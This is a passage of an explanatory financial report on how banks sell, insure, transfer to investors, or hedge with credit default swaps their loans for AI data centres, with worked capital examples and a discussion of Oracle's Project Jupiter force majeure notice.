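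Or the bank may fear a larger loss if it keeps the loan. At a margin of two percentage points, the $300m loan earns $6m a year, so the $45m loss from selling at 85 cents on the dollar equals seven and a half years of that income. If the project failed and the bank recovered 60 cents on the dollar, it would lose $120m. Ignoring the interest, selling at 85 cents is the better choice only if the bank puts the chance of failure above 37.5%, or above 25% if the price is 90 cents. But a bank could sell at 85 cents without expecting the project to fail, because it values the lending room or wants to limit its worst possible loss.

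One bank's sale can also affect banks that sell nothing. A lender that plans to hold its share until repayment can usually keep it in its accounts at close to par, unless it expects the borrower to miss payments. A lender that has formally put its share up for sale generally has to value it at no more than the market price. If every lender to Project Jupiter had to value its share at 85 cents on the dollar, their combined loss would be $2.7bn. The risk of such losses gives arrangers a reason to discourage smaller members of the group from selling at low prices, and may help explain why quotes stayed near 90 cents with little trading.

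### The size of the sales

HSBC's $300m was less than 2% of the New Mexico loan. If ING and Société Générale sold everything they had on offer, the three banks together would shed $1.1bn, including about $625m in loans for Oracle's three sites. That $625m is just over 1% of the $56bn that banks had lent to build the sites. Buyers may not pay the same price for the rest, especially if many banks try to sell before the end of the same year.

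Prices from such a small sample could make the whole market look worse or better than it is. A bank may first sell the loans that worry it most, as HSBC may have done in New Mexico, or it may start with those that buyers will take at a small discount and keep the rest. The winning bids for individual loans on ING's mixed list could have shown which was happening, but only if they became public.

Sales between banks also help the banking system less than they help the seller. When Crédit Agricole offered its Hong Kong loan to other banks in July, a sale would have increased its capacity to lend but reduced the buyer's by the same amount. A sale reduces banks' total exposure only if the buyer is an insurer, a fund or another investor outside the banking system.

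Bond refinancings can move much more of the debt to such investors. The $15bn planned for Hubbard was nearly fourteen times the combined size of the three banks' November sales, and it would have repaid the banks at par.

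## Buying credit insurance on the loans

A bank that doesn't want to sell a loan at 85 or 90 cents on the dollar can keep it and pay an insurer to share the loss if the borrower defaults. Insurers call this non-trade credit insurance. The more familiar trade credit insurance protects companies against non-payment, for example when a customer becomes insolvent (S&P Global Market Intelligence, 2026). Trade invoices usually fall due within months, whereas a data-centre loan can run for years.

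Banks are the main buyers of non-trade credit insurance, though private-credit funds also buy it. A bank that buys it remains the lender, collects the interest and must still pay out the rest of a construction loan as the developer draws it. Because no new lender joins the loan, the bank avoids much of the negotiation that a sale requires.

### What the insurer pays and when

The bank pays a premium, and the insurer promises to cover an agreed percentage of the losses on a specific loan. Several insurers usually share the cover on a large loan, and each one's share is called its "line". They normally want the bank to keep part of the risk, so that it still has a reason to monitor the borrower.

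If the project company fails to pay interest or principal when due, the bank notifies the insurers and a waiting period begins. This period varies by policy but commonly lasts several months, during which the company may catch up on its payments or agree new terms with its lenders. The bank then submits its claim, and the insurers check it and pay.

The insurance does not pay out just because the loan's market price falls. It also does not pay out if construction is delayed or a tenant leaves, as long as the project company keeps paying its lenders. Construction budgets often include loan interest, so a failing project may keep paying for months with borrowed money.

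Suppose a borrower defaults on a fully drawn $1bn loan and insurers cover half of it. The insurers pay the bank $500m, either at once or on the dates the borrower's payments were due. If the bank later recovers $600m by selling the building, the insurers receive half, or $300m. The insurers and the bank each lose $200m.

Insurers have a good record of paying, but on much smaller sums. Simpson (2026), in *Global CPRI Claims Review 2025*, reports that the broker Willis Towers Watson (WTW) counted $85.4m of credit and political-risk claims in its database for 2025. That was the highest total in five years, yet the single $500m claim in the example would be nearly six times as large. Simpson says insurers had disputed no claims in the broker's experience, though claims with a Russian connection often needed government licences that could affect the timing. A data-centre claim would probably not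 need such licences, but with far more money at stake, insurers would have more reason to check whether the bank had kept to the policy's terms.

### The effect on a bank's capital

European bank regulators let a bank treat a suitable insurance policy much like a guarantee. The bank loses money on the insured share only if the borrower defaults and the insurer also fails to pay, so the rules apply the insurer's risk weight to that share and the borrower's to the rest.

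To free capital, a policy must give the bank a direct claim on the insurer and let it claim promptly, without first suing the borrower. The insurer must not be able to cancel the cover because the borrower is in trouble. A policy with many exclusions may protect the bank against some losses and still free no capital.

Take the $1bn construction loan with a 130% risk weight, and suppose that insurers with a 50% weight cover half of it:

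risk-weighted assets = ($500m × 130%) + ($500m × 50%) = $900m

Without insurance the figure is $1.3bn. At a 12% capital ratio, the required capital falls from $156m to $108m, which saves $48m. For any loan:

capital saved = insured amount × (borrower's weight − insurer's weight) × capital ratio

The saving depends heavily on who the borrower is:

| $1bn loan, with insurers covering half | Capital before | Capital after | Saving |
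|---|---|---|---|
| Project not yet operating | $156m | $108m | $48m |
| Ordinary operating project | $120m | $90m | $30m |
| Operating project of high quality | $96m | $78m | $18m |
| Company rated BBB | $90m | $75m | $15m |
| Company rated A | $60m | $60m | $0 |

Insurance is therefore most useful for construction loans. It frees no capital on a direct loan to an A-rated hyperscaler, but a bank might still insure that loan to stay within its exposure limits. In the earlier example, one tenant and its three project companies owed a bank $10.5bn, against a limit of $10bn. Insuring half of each $3bn project loan would reduce that exposure to $6bn. The bank would then have $4.5bn of exposure to insurers, which it could spread among many of them.

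Selling half of the $1bn construction loan would free $78m of capital, compared with $48m from insurance. But at 90 cents on the dollar, the bank would lose $50m on the sale and have only $28m more spare capital. Insurance avoids an immediate loss, although the bank pays a premium every year. Insurers can see the same price quotes, so they would probably charge a great deal to cover a loan already trading at 90 cents, if they agreed to cover it at all.

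If the bank insured half the loan, it could spend about $6m of its $20m yearly margin on the premium, or 1.2% of the insured amount, and still earn the same return on its capital, about 13%. It might pay more if it valued the protection itself or badly needed room under its limits.

American banks don't get this capital benefit, according to Azi Larsen of Marsh, the world's biggest insurance broker. *Marsh Says Fed Should Ease Up on Banks That Insure AI Loans* (Duarte and Johnson, 2026) reports that US lenders are nevertheless buying more of the insurance to cap their exposure to particular borrowers or industries. Marsh, which earns money by arranging such policies, is urging US regulators to change the rule, and Larsen hoped for a positive answer by the end of the year. On 10 November Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the Fed would complete its latest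 capital rules within weeks. A favourable change would help American banks but also increase their demand for cover from the insurers that European banks already use.

### The Barclays and HSBC talks

In October 2026 Barclays was asking insurers about cover for more than $10bn of AI-infrastructure debt. According to Claims Journal's *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (2026), people familiar with the talks described them as exploratory and said the bank had not decided on the size or timing of any deal. One of them said Barclays wanted insurers to take more than half of the credit risk on some of the loans. The bank declined to comment. Two weeks later, Duarte and Johnson still described the bank as looking for cover.

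If insurers covered half of $10bn in construction loans on the terms in the example, Barclays would free $480m of capital, enough to support about $3.1bn of new uninsured construction loans. The real saving would probably be smaller, because some of the debt may be owed by operating projects or highly rated companies, and large banks often calculate their own risk weights. The insurers would add $5bn of exposure to one industry through a single bank.

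HSBC was also holding preliminary talks with insurers, according to *HSBC Seeks to Hedge Data Center Debt With Credit Risk Insurance* (Duarte and Baigorri, 30 October 2026). It had first asked about insuring a portfolio made up entirely of data-centre loans, but by late October it was discussing a series of project-finance loans, only some of them connected with AI. Insurers may have preferred the mix because it would use up less of their capacity for data-centre risk, but HSBC may simply have wanted to insure its other loans as well. A spokesperson described the plans as normal portfolio management.

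The stories about the two banks' talks rely on unnamed sources, and the same Bloomberg reporter, Esteban Duarte, co-wrote both. The stories are good evidence that the banks were interested in buying insurance, but not that insurers were willing to sell them billions of dollars of it.

### How full the insurers are

WTW surveys credit and political-risk insurers every year about how much they can cover on one deal and which industries they are exposed to. *Credit and Political Risk Insurance Capacity Survey and Market Update 2025* covered 75 insurers, up from 67 a year earlier (Ashworth, 2025). The May 2026 edition found that credit insurers had taken on more data-centre exposure. It also reported that several sellers of non-trade cover were "approaching sector limits" or "already full on data center exposure", as quoted in Claims Journal.

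"Several" could be a small minority if the 2026 edition covered about as many insurers as the previous one. But those insurers could include some of the largest sellers of this cover, and the shortage would then be more serious than it looks from their number alone.

Marsh had made a similar statement in April, when the firm's Alex Wolfson said that insurers protecting lenders against default were starting to reach their capacity limits (Recamara, 2026, *AI data centres put insurers’ capacity and credit risk under stress test*). Brokers have some reason to stress scarcity, since it encourages clients to buy early or try new kinds of policy. But they also have a reason to play it down, because they earn nothing when an insurer turns a client away.

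Coface and Allianz were less worried, saying in Global Trade Review's *Risk, reframed* (September 2026) that they had no concerns about capacity at present. Both companies want customers to keep asking for cover, so they have a reason to sound confident. They may also not have been thinking mainly of bank loans, since the article deals with several kinds of data-centre insurance.

The wider credit insurance market was also growing. Gallagher's *Structured Credit and Political Risk Insurance Market Update* (2026) put the total cover available for a single contract with a government above $4bn for the first time, and the cover available for credit risk only slightly lower. Simpson reported in January that capacity was increasing and prices were falling.

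These figures don't rule out a shortage of cover for data-centre loans, because an insurer that has reached its data-centre limit may still have plenty of room for ships and mines. Insurers also usually offer less than their maximum. Ashworth argues that an insurer that only ever covers $30m or $50m of a deal doesn't need a theoretical capacity of $150m. If every insurer offered a third of its maximum, $4bn of capacity would provide about $1.3bn of actual cover.

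Much larger figures are quoted for property insurance on the buildings, which is a different product. Risk & Insurance's *Data Centers Are Overbuying Insurance* cites an estimate by Willis, a WTW business, that the market can provide up to $15bn of cover for a large data centre. That cover pays for physical damage, such as from a fire. If the tenant leaves an undamaged building and the project company defaults, the property insurers owe the bank nothing.

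Lenders care about both property insurance and credit insurance. In *Data center insurance's next challenges* (Snape, 2026), Joe Peiser of the broker Aon said that outside financing often requires more property cover than a hyperscaler would normally buy. *Boom in Hyperscale Data Centers Puts Re/Insurers to the Test* (Delpuech, 2026) puts the insurable value of one campus at up to $30bn. Delpuech expects owners to bear much of the risk of interrupted business and lost computer equipment themselves. Gaps in property cover can also lead to credit claims. If a fire stops the rent and the owner has too little insurance for lost income, the project company may miss its loan payments and the credit insurers may have to pay.

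### Why an insurer reaches its limit

An insurer must hold capital against the claims it might face, and it limits its exposure to single borrowers and industries for the same reasons as a bank. Suppose ten insurers each allow themselves $50m on any one loan and $500m on all data centres. Together they can cover half of a $1bn loan. After ten such loans, each insurer has reached its $500m limit and can cover no more. Those loans total $10bn, about the amount for which Barclays was seeking cover.

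Insurers are slow to regain capacity to cover new loans. They can usually reconsider a property policy when it comes up for renewal, often after a year, but a credit policy that frees capital for the bank normally has to stay in force until the borrower repays or refinances. If a project company can't sell bonds to repay its construction loan, the delay ties up the insurers' capacity as well as the banks'.

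Insurers can reduce the danger by covering many borrowers in small amounts. Todd Lynady of WTW described this to Global Trade Review as "a few hundred million here, a few hundred million there", but warned that the market was paying too little attention to "stacking and clashing of risk". Risks could stack up in this way if many of the borrowers shared a tenant.

Insurance groups may have further exposure through their investments. An insurer that buys a data-centre bond lends its own money, whereas a credit insurer collects a premium and promises to pay if another lender's loan defaults. The bond purchase can help to repay a construction bank in full, but credit insurance leaves the bank holding the loan. Officials at the Bank for International Settlements warned in March that off-balance-sheet debt was increasing insurers' exposure to hyperscalers, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’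 Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026). A group that invests in such debt and also insures bank loans could lose money in both businesses if one large tenant stopped paying.

### Making the available cover go further

Wolfson said the capacity limits had prompted work on portfolio and excess-of-loss cover for banks and private-credit funds. A portfolio policy insures many loans together. Under excess-of-loss cover, the lender bears all losses up to an agreed amount, and insurers pay losses above that amount, up to a maximum.

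For example, a bank has ten $1bn loans and would lose $400m on each one that failed. It could insure half of every loan, which would commit insurers to as much as $5bn. Or it could bear the first $1bn of losses on the whole portfolio and buy cover for the next $2bn:

| Loans that fail | Total loss | Insurers' loss if they cover half of each loan | Insurers' loss under excess-of-loss cover |
|---|---|---|---|
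| 1 | $400m | $200m | $0 |
| 3 | $1.2bn | $600m | $200m |
| 5 | $2bn | $1bn | $1bn |
| 8 | $3.2bn | $1.6bn | $2bn |

The excess-of-loss policy commits insurers to $3bn less and pays nothing if only one or two projects fail, but it gives the bank more help in a disaster. Its effect on capital is also harder to predict, because regulators apply separate rules when a bank keeps the first losses on a portfolio. Insurers can charge little for the upper layer only if they think it unlikely that many loans will fail together. That is hard to argue for data centres that share tenants and would all suffer from a slump in AI.

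Insurers can also increase the amount of cover they sell by paying a second company, the reinsurer, to take part of the risk. If an insurer with a $500m limit passes on 60% of every policy, it can sell $1.25bn of cover and keep only $500m of the risk. Swiss Re's *Time to build* (2026) says that reinsurance plays a central role in providing capacity for large investment programmes, and that other investors' capital can help. Swiss Re has an interest in saying so because it sells reinsurance, but the arithmetic holds for any reinsurer with spare capacity. Reinsurers also have limits, and ten insurers that rely on the same one may all have to stop selling cover when it reaches its limit.

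New insurers start with no data-centre loans on their books. Across credit and political-risk insurance in general, added capacity from existing insurers and new entrants largely met the higher demand from banks and companies in 2025, according to Global Reinsurance's *Howden Re expects disciplined growth and gradual softening*. The 2025 WTW survey showed a net increase of eight insurers. If each provided $500m of cover for data centres, the total would be $4bn, less than the $5bn Barclays would need to insure half of its $10bn.

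The newcomers would also need strong credit ratings to be as useful to banks. If an insurer rated BBB, with a 75% risk weight, covered half of the $1bn construction loan, the bank would save $33m of capital instead of $48m.

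## Transferring risk to investors and hedging with credit default swaps

A bank that can't get enough insurance can pay investors to take on the risk. In a significant risk transfer (SRT), the bank keeps its loans and investors bear the first losses, up to a fixed amount. This works best on a pool of unrelated loans, but many data-centre loans depend on the same few tenants. A bank can also buy a credit default swap (CDS), a traded contract that pays out if a named company defaults. Swaps trade on tenants such as Oracle and Meta, but the bank's borrower is usually a project company.

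### How an SRT works

The bank chooses a pool of loans and sells notes linked to it, mainly to institutional investors such as credit funds. The investors pay cash for the notes at the start, and the bank pays them interest, called a coupon. If a loan in the pool defaults, the bank works out its loss and keeps that much of the investors' cash. When the deal ends, the investors get back whatever remains.

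Suppose investors buy $250m of notes and one loan then loses $40m. The notes' principal falls to $210m, and the bank then pays the coupon only on that amount. The bank bears any losses beyond the original $250m. Bankers call the investors' portion the "first-loss slice".

The bank already has the investors' cash, so it doesn't have to rely on an insurer to pay a claim years later. The bank remains the lender, as it does with insurance.

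Banks have used SRTs for many kinds of loans. *Recycling Risk*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Cortes, Fernandez Dionis and colleagues (2025), puts the total value of the loan pools since 2016 at more than $1tn. The investors' notes cover only a small part of that. Pools of data-centre loans were still a new and minor part of the market in December 2025, according to *Morgan Stanley considers offloading some of its data-center exposure* (Duarte, Seligson and Scigliuzzo, 2025).

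### The capital saved on a $2bn pool

Suppose an American bank has a $2bn pool of loans with a 100% risk weight, which existing US rules apply to most loans to companies. At a 12% capital ratio, it needs $240m of capital. It then sells $250m of notes, which cover the first losses, up to 12.5% of the pool.

The bank needs no capital for that slice because it holds the investors' cash. For the other $1.75bn, US banks can use a calculation called the simplified supervisory formula. If no loan in the pool is seriously overdue, the formula comes to roughly:

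risk weight = 12.5 × 0.5K × e^(−(A − K) ÷ 0.5K) ÷ (1 − A)

A is the share of the pool that investors cover, here 0.125. K is 8% of the pool's average risk weight, here 0.08, and e is about 2.718. The result is 18.6%, but the rules set a minimum of 20%, so the bank needs $42m of capital ($1.75bn × 0.20 × 0.12) and the deal frees $198m.

A 10% coupon costs the bank $25m a year. The $198m can support $1.65bn of new loans, which earn $33m a year at the two-point margin used in earlier examples. The bank therefore gains $8m a year, before any losses on the new loans. It would break even at a coupon of 13.2%, or somewhat more if it earned interest on the investors' cash.

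Selling the whole pool at 90 cents on the dollar would be much worse for the bank's capital. It would free all $240m but lose $200m immediately, so the bank would have only $40m more capital to support new lending. However, a sale would remove the risk completely.

The size of the slice also matters:

| Losses that investors cover | Risk weight on the rest | Capital still needed | Capital freed | Yearly cost at a 10% coupon |
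|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 8% ($160m) | 54% | $120m | $120m | $16m |
| First 10% ($200m) | 34% | $73m | $167m | $20m |
| First 12.5% ($250m) | 20% | $42m | $198m | $25m |
| First 15% ($300m) | 20% | $41m | $199m | $30m |

Increasing the slice that investors cover from 12.5% to 15% of the pool costs another $5m a year and frees only about $1m more capital, because the risk weight on the rest has already reached its minimum. A riskier pool needs a thicker slice. If supervisors treated the loans as property development, with a 150% risk weight, investors would have to cover about 21% of the pool, or roughly $430m, before the weight on the rest fell to 20%.

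The capital saving can shrink when borrowers fall behind on payments. If one of 20 equal loans is 90 days overdue, the formula raises the risk weight on the bank's part from 20% to about 45%. The bank then needs $94m of capital instead of $42m, even though it has not yet lost any money.

A rule change could have a similar effect. If regulators replaced the 0.5 in the formula with 1, for example, the weight would be 65% and the deal would free only about $103m.

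An SRT may also help less when a bank has reached its limit for one tenant or sector. Investors have taken on $250m of possible losses, but the bank still has $1.75bn at risk. It gains little room under the limit if it counts the full value of its loans, but could gain a lot if it counts only the losses it estimates are likely.

### When the loans share a tenant

Suppose the $2bn pool contains 20 loans of $100m, and each loses 40% if it defaults. Investors can absorb six defaults, which cost $240m. A seventh would use up the notes and leave the bank with a $30m loss.

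If ten of the loans depend on one tenant and all default when that tenant leaves, the pool loses $400m. The investors lose their whole $250m and the bank bears the other $150m, more than three times the $42m of capital it held against its part of the pool. The formula uses the loans' average risk weight and how many are overdue, but not whether they depend on the same tenant.

Suppose each of the 20 loans has a 5% chance of defaulting during the deal. If the defaults are unrelated, the chance that seven or more loans default and investors lose everything is about 1 in 30,000. If ten of the loans default together when a shared tenant leaves, and the tenant has a 5% chance of leaving, the chance that investors lose everything is about 1 in 20.

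The average loss on the pool is $40m whether or not the loans share a tenant. The investors' average loss falls to about $32m when they do, because the bank bears pool losses above $250m. But a fund that can tolerate several small losses may not survive one large one, especially if its other AI investments lose value at the same time. Tony Trzcinka, a bond manager at Impax Asset Management, told Bloomberg in October that the market's reaction had confirmed how closely these debts were linked and how much they relied on the same underlying assets.

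Investors may therefore ask for a higher coupon, because they could already earn high returns on data-centre debt without agreeing to take the first losses on a pool. By late October at least 18 data-centre financings in the junk-bond and leveraged-loan markets had double-digit yields, according to the same Bloomberg article. Loans for the neocloud Volta yielded between 11.21% and 11.75%, as 李 reported in *不予兜底！高盛、摩根大通拒绝承销11%高息AI芯片贷，AI融资风险谁来接？*. Volta was a new company with unrated loans, so a pool of loans backed by stronger tenants could pay less. Still, a bank that breaks even at a coupon of 13.2% can offer investors little more than these yields without losing money.

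Or investors may insist on a mixed pool. If only five of the 20 loans are for data centres, and all five default, the $200m loss takes most of the investors' money but none of the bank's. If the other 15 loans are for toll roads, wind farms and hospitals, a slump in AI is unlikely to cause many more defaults. But the bank then has to use some of the investors' money to cover loans it may not have needed to hedge.

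### Investors who borrow from banks

Some investors buy notes partly with borrowed money, which can return the risk to the banking system. Suppose a fund pays for the $250m of notes with $100m of its own and $150m borrowed from a second bank. If the shared tenant leaves and the pool loses $400m, the notes are wiped out and the fund loses its $100m. If it has no other assets, it can't repay the loan, and the second bank loses $150m. The bank that made the data-centre loans loses the $150m that the notes don't cover, so the two banks together bear $300m of the $400m.

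Cortes and colleagues warn that the growth of SRTs could increase borrowing in the financial system in this way, and that investors eager for high returns could weaken lending standards. In October 2025 they judged that stronger regulation and the market's small size had so far contained the danger. A year later, the Bank of England warned that banks could still carry AI risk indirectly through their loans to private-credit funds, according to 李. That warning was about lending to such funds in general, but it also applies when a fund uses the loan to buy SRT notes.

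The IMF paper also mentions rollover risk, the danger that funding can't be renewed when it comes due. A fund may have borrowed for a shorter period than the notes last. The bank has a similar problem if the notes mature before the data-centre loans do. In the example, the bank would again need up to $198m of capital for the old pool, after already using that capital to make new loans. It would have to sell new notes, perhaps in a worse market, or find the capital elsewhere.

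### Which banks have tried it

Duarte and colleagues reported that Morgan Stanley was in talks about an SRT in December 2025, with no assurance of a deal, and was also considering other hedges and sales. The bank had good reason to look for buyers because in October 2025 it had arranged more than $27bn of debt for Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, although it did not necessarily keep all of it.

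HSBC was in preliminary talks the following September to transfer risk on more than $1 billion of loans related to data centres, according to 金融界's *汇丰拟就逾10亿美元数据中心相关贷款筹划风险转移交易* (2026). JPMorgan, Citi and the Spanish bank BBVA followed in November. EconoTimes reported on BBVA two days before it covered the two American banks in *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers*.

| Bank | Date of report | Loans | Stage |
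|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | 4 December 2025 | Loans to AI-infrastructure businesses, no size given | Preliminary talks |
| HSBC | 18 September 2026 | More than $1bn for data centres and other AI infrastructure | Preliminary talks, terms could change |
| BBVA | 26 November 2026 | About €2bn of project finance, perhaps a quarter of it for data centres | Discussing a structure with investors |
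| JPMorgan and Citigroup | 28 November 2026 | AI loans, no size given | Seeking investors |

None of these reports describes a completed deal. Citing an earlier Bloomberg report, 李 wrote in October 2026 that Morgan Stanley had used an SRT to transfer some of its data-centre risk. But the Bloomberg report of December 2025 described only talks, so 李's claim is weak evidence that the bank completed a deal.

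Some smaller or less public deals probably went through. In August Wallstreetcn, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that some lenders were using risk transfers to manage their share of more than $50bn of construction debt for sites leased to Oracle. The article doesn't include the lenders' names or the amount of risk they had passed on. That amount could have been a small part of the total, since banks were still trying to sell the loans.

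The evidence for the November plans is also thin, because EconoTimes doesn't give a source for its information about JPMorgan and Citigroup. The plans are plausible, since both banks had marketed SRTs in 2025 and banks often adjust their balance sheets before year-end. According to EconoTimes, the two banks wanted to make room for more AI lending and were not leaving the business.

JPMorgan and Citigroup also lend to some of the same borrowers. EconoTimes noted that both had contributed to a $6.6bn loan to Bridge Data Centres. If both put their shares of that loan into their pools, an investor who bought notes from each bank would be exposed to the same borrower twice.

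BBVA's plan looks like an answer to the problem of shared tenants. Data-centre loans would make up a quarter of the €2bn portfolio, or €500m. If every one of them failed and lost 40%, the €200m loss would fit within a 12.5% first-loss slice of €250m. This calculation is only an illustration, because BBVA had not announced the size of the slice. HSBC had moved to a similar mix in its talks with insurers.

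BBVA had found a buyer for a different kind of risk a month earlier. The European Investment Bank Group agreed to invest €259m in two of BBVA's synthetic securitisations, the technique behind SRT. The Brussels Times' *Investment deal unlocks €1.3b for Spain’s SMEs, with €200m for green projects* (2026) reported that the deal should free up about €1.3bn to lend to small and medium-sized Spanish companies. A large pool of small companies is unlikely to fail because one customer leaves. The investor was also a public body, owned by the EU's member states, that wanted to encourage this lending, so the deal is weak evidence of whether a private fund would buy data-centre risk at a similar price.

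The wider SRT market was also growing more slowly than AI debt. Respondents to a Bloomberg Intelligence survey published in June 2025 expected worldwide SRT sales to grow by an average of 11% a year over the next two years. Borrowing for AI infrastructure had almost doubled by July 2026. To keep up, SRT investors would have to accept a much larger share of AI loans in their pools.

### Hedging with credit default swaps

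A bank can arrange a CDS much faster than an SRT. The bank pays a yearly premium, and the seller compensates it if the named company defaults. CDS prices are in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. At 200 basis points, protection on $100m of debt costs $2m a year. If the company defaults and its bonds are then worth 40 cents on the dollar, the seller pays the bank $60m.

This is a close match for a bank that has lent money directly to Oracle. It is a rougher match for a loan to a project company that rents a building to Oracle. Suppose the bank holds $100m of such a loan and buys $100m of protection on Oracle. The outcome depends on what goes wrong:

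| What happens | Loss on the loan | CDS payment | Net result before premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project fails but Oracle keeps paying its own debts | $40m | $0 | $40m loss |
| Oracle defaults and another tenant takes the building | $0 | $60m | $60m gain |
| Oracle defaults and the building stays empty | $70m | $60m | $10m loss |

The project could fail without Oracle defaulting if, for instance, construction ran late and Oracle used a clause in the lease to leave. The CDS would pay nothing because Oracle would still be paying its debts. Similarly, lenders who use a swap on Meta to hedge a loan to a data centre it rents are protected only if Meta itself defaults.

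The swap can still help if Oracle gets into difficulty without defaulting. As investors worry more, the price of protection rises, and a bank that bought it earlier can sell its swap at a profit. That profit may offset some of the fall in the market value of its project loan. But if the worries are mainly about one building, the loan may lose value while the swap's price barely changes.

Accounting creates another mismatch, because a bank normally has to report changes in a swap's market value as they happen, but not those of a loan it plans to keep. If Oracle's credit improves, the bank may report a loss on the swap and no matching gain on the loan. The swap may not much reduce the capital the bank has to hold against the loan, either. To qualify for a reduction under the Basel standards, a swap generally has to cover the loan's own borrower, and a swap on a tenant such as Oracle usually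 doesn't.

### How hedging can raise the price

When banks buy protection against a tenant's default, they can push up the price for every buyer. The dealers who sell it usually don't want to keep the risk, so they buy protection from others or short the tenant's bonds. If many banks want to hedge the same tenant at once and few investors want to take the other side, the price has to rise until more sellers appear.

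If banks used swaps to hedge only a tenth of the $56bn of construction debt for Oracle's three sites, they would need to buy $5.6bn of protection on one company.

A higher CDS price can then raise Oracle's borrowing costs. An investor who can earn more by selling protection on Oracle will want a higher yield to buy its bonds. Lenders may also see the rising price as a warning and buy more protection, which pushes the price up further. This can happen even if Oracle's finances have not changed.

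According to Duarte and colleagues, Morgan Stanley analysts wrote in a research report that banks and other lenders involved in Oracle's construction loans were likely a key driver of the rise in Oracle's CDS price in late 2025. Morgan Stanley trades in these markets, so its analysts were well placed to notice who was buying. The price may also have risen because Oracle had borrowed tens of billions of dollars, which gave investors a reason to think a default had become more likely.

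Hedging makes the CDS price harder to interpret. The yearly chance of default is roughly the CDS price divided by the share of the debt investors would lose in a default. If they would lose 60%, a price of 300 basis points implies a 5% chance of default each year. If banks' hedging accounts for 100 of those basis points, the remaining 200 imply a chance of only about 3.3%.

### The October 2026 records

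The cost of protection against default by Oracle, SpaceX, Nvidia and Meta reached record highs in the week of 19 October 2026, according to Bloomberg. Bloomberg said prices for several companies, including Oracle, SpaceX and the chipmaker Broadcom, were more typical of borrowers with junk ratings. Oracle still had an investment-grade rating.

Banks' hedging may have contributed to the increase, but so may other events that week. Claims Journal reported that Meta's plans to increase its capital spending had revived fears that it would issue more debt. Investors were also rapidly closing bets on AI, and technology shares fell sharply. According to Wallstreetcn, signs of caution in the credit market reached their highest level in more than a year. The records are good evidence that protection had become expensive, but they can't show how much of the increase came from banks hedging their loans.

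On Monday 26 October Pablo Salame, co-chief investment officer of the hedge-fund firm Citadel, said the credit market was "getting jammed right now because it hasn't figured out a good way" to pass on the risks of AI borrowing. Citadel is separate from Citadel Securities, the trading firm that had also warned about the volume of AI debt. Salame may have had an interest in describing a shortage of buyers, since a hedge fund can earn more when banks are desperate to shed risk. But his remark is consistent with the efforts Barclays, HSBC and others were making to find insurers or investors.

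Salame also said that AI needed capital at a time when lenders were becoming more cautious. Better hedges would not necessarily solve that problem. Even if a bank designed an SRT with a sensible mix of loans and a thick first-loss slice, investors might want a coupon above the bank's break-even point.

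## What investors object to in the contracts and the buildings

Investors have some concerns about data-centre debt that a higher yield doesn't resolve. Bloomberg reported in October that investors were increasingly worried about clauses that let a large customer cancel or leave. Others objected to the sites, which can be remote or short of power.

### Customers that can leave if the building is late

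One hedge fund refused a data-centre deal because the other party could walk away if the project ran more than three months late. A partner at a top-ten law firm had seen similar deals in which the customer buying the computing power could leave after a delay of 180 days or more. Both spoke anonymously about particular deals, so their accounts don't establish how common such clauses are.

A credit rating measures how likely a tenant is to pay what it owes. A tenant that ends its lease under a late-delivery clause owes no more rent, however strong its finances. Suppose a tenant has a 1% chance of defaulting during construction, the building has a 30% chance of being more than three months late, and the tenant would leave in a third of those cases. The lenders then have about an 11% chance of losing the tenant, almost all of it because of construction delays. If the tenant could leave only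 after a delay of 180 days, which had a 15% chance of happening, and would still leave in a third of those cases, the lenders' risk would fall to about 6%.

A tenant that still needs the space will often wait. It has more reason to leave if it agreed to pay $100m a year and similar space now costs $70m. If it left, the lenders would have to find a new tenant after rents had fallen by 30%.

A data centre's tenant may be a neocloud that rents the building and sells computing power to an AI company. If the AI company leaves, the neocloud still owes rent but may be unable to pay it, so lenders need to check both the lease and the computing contract.

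Customers have a fair reason to want these clauses. An AI company that needs chips running by a certain date may have to rent elsewhere if the building is late, and it won't want to pay twice.

### Oracle's force majeure notice

Investors became more worried after Oracle sent a force majeure notice to the developer of its Project Jupiter campus in New Mexico. Such a notice can excuse a company from a duty, or give it more time, because of events outside its control. Bloomberg first reported the notice on 24 September 2026. According to *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026), Oracle wanted to delay payments if the campus missed its planned opening in 2028, not to leave the project.

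The details of the lease come from one unnamed person who spoke to Reuters, in a report published in BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). This person said Oracle could not terminate the lease under any circumstances. The developer belongs to the investment firm Blue Owl, which has about $3bn of equity in the project. Oracle pays a lower rent during construction, which gives Blue Owl a 9% return on that equity, and the expected return rises to about 11% once the campus is finished. The force majeure notice lets Oracle pay the lower rent for longer, but Blue Owl would still receive the higher rent for the full period originally agreed.

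The difference between the two returns on $3bn of equity is about $60m a year, which is small compared with the project's $18bn loan. The same person said Oracle was responsible for the debt costs, so the lenders should keep receiving interest during a delay. But they would have to wait longer for a finished building that could be refinanced, and would depend on Oracle's credit until then.

The source also said that Oracle was responsible for securing power. Such a term normally protects the landlord by making the tenant bear the consequences of a delay. But if a force majeure clause lets the tenant postpone the higher rent anyway, the landlord bears part of the cost. Lenders therefore have to read the exceptions to a tenant's duties as closely as the duties.

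The campus needs a gas pipeline and an air-quality permit because gas-fed fuel cells are to supply its 2.45 gigawatts of power. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* that the pipeline had been delayed to February 2027 after the state twice refused its route. An environmental group had also challenged the permit, but the state's Supreme Court rejected the challenge and lifted a stay on the permit on 17 September (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). The ruling came a week before news of the notice broke, and regulators still had to decide on the permit.

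Oracle said the project remained on schedule. It also said the force majeure notice did not mean an exit and that both sides remained aligned, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*. Blue Owl replied that the notice "does not change the financial commitments", neither accepting nor disputing Oracle's claim. According to Ehsan, ING was reportedly auctioning a $25m share of the project's loan in early November, though not necessarily because of the notice.

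Oracle had a financial reason to postpone payments. Wheatley reports that Oracle spent $28.5bn on capital projects in its latest quarter and had negative free cash flow of about $5bn. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, described its cash position as the "most tenuous" of the major hyperscalers.

### The search for power in New Mexico

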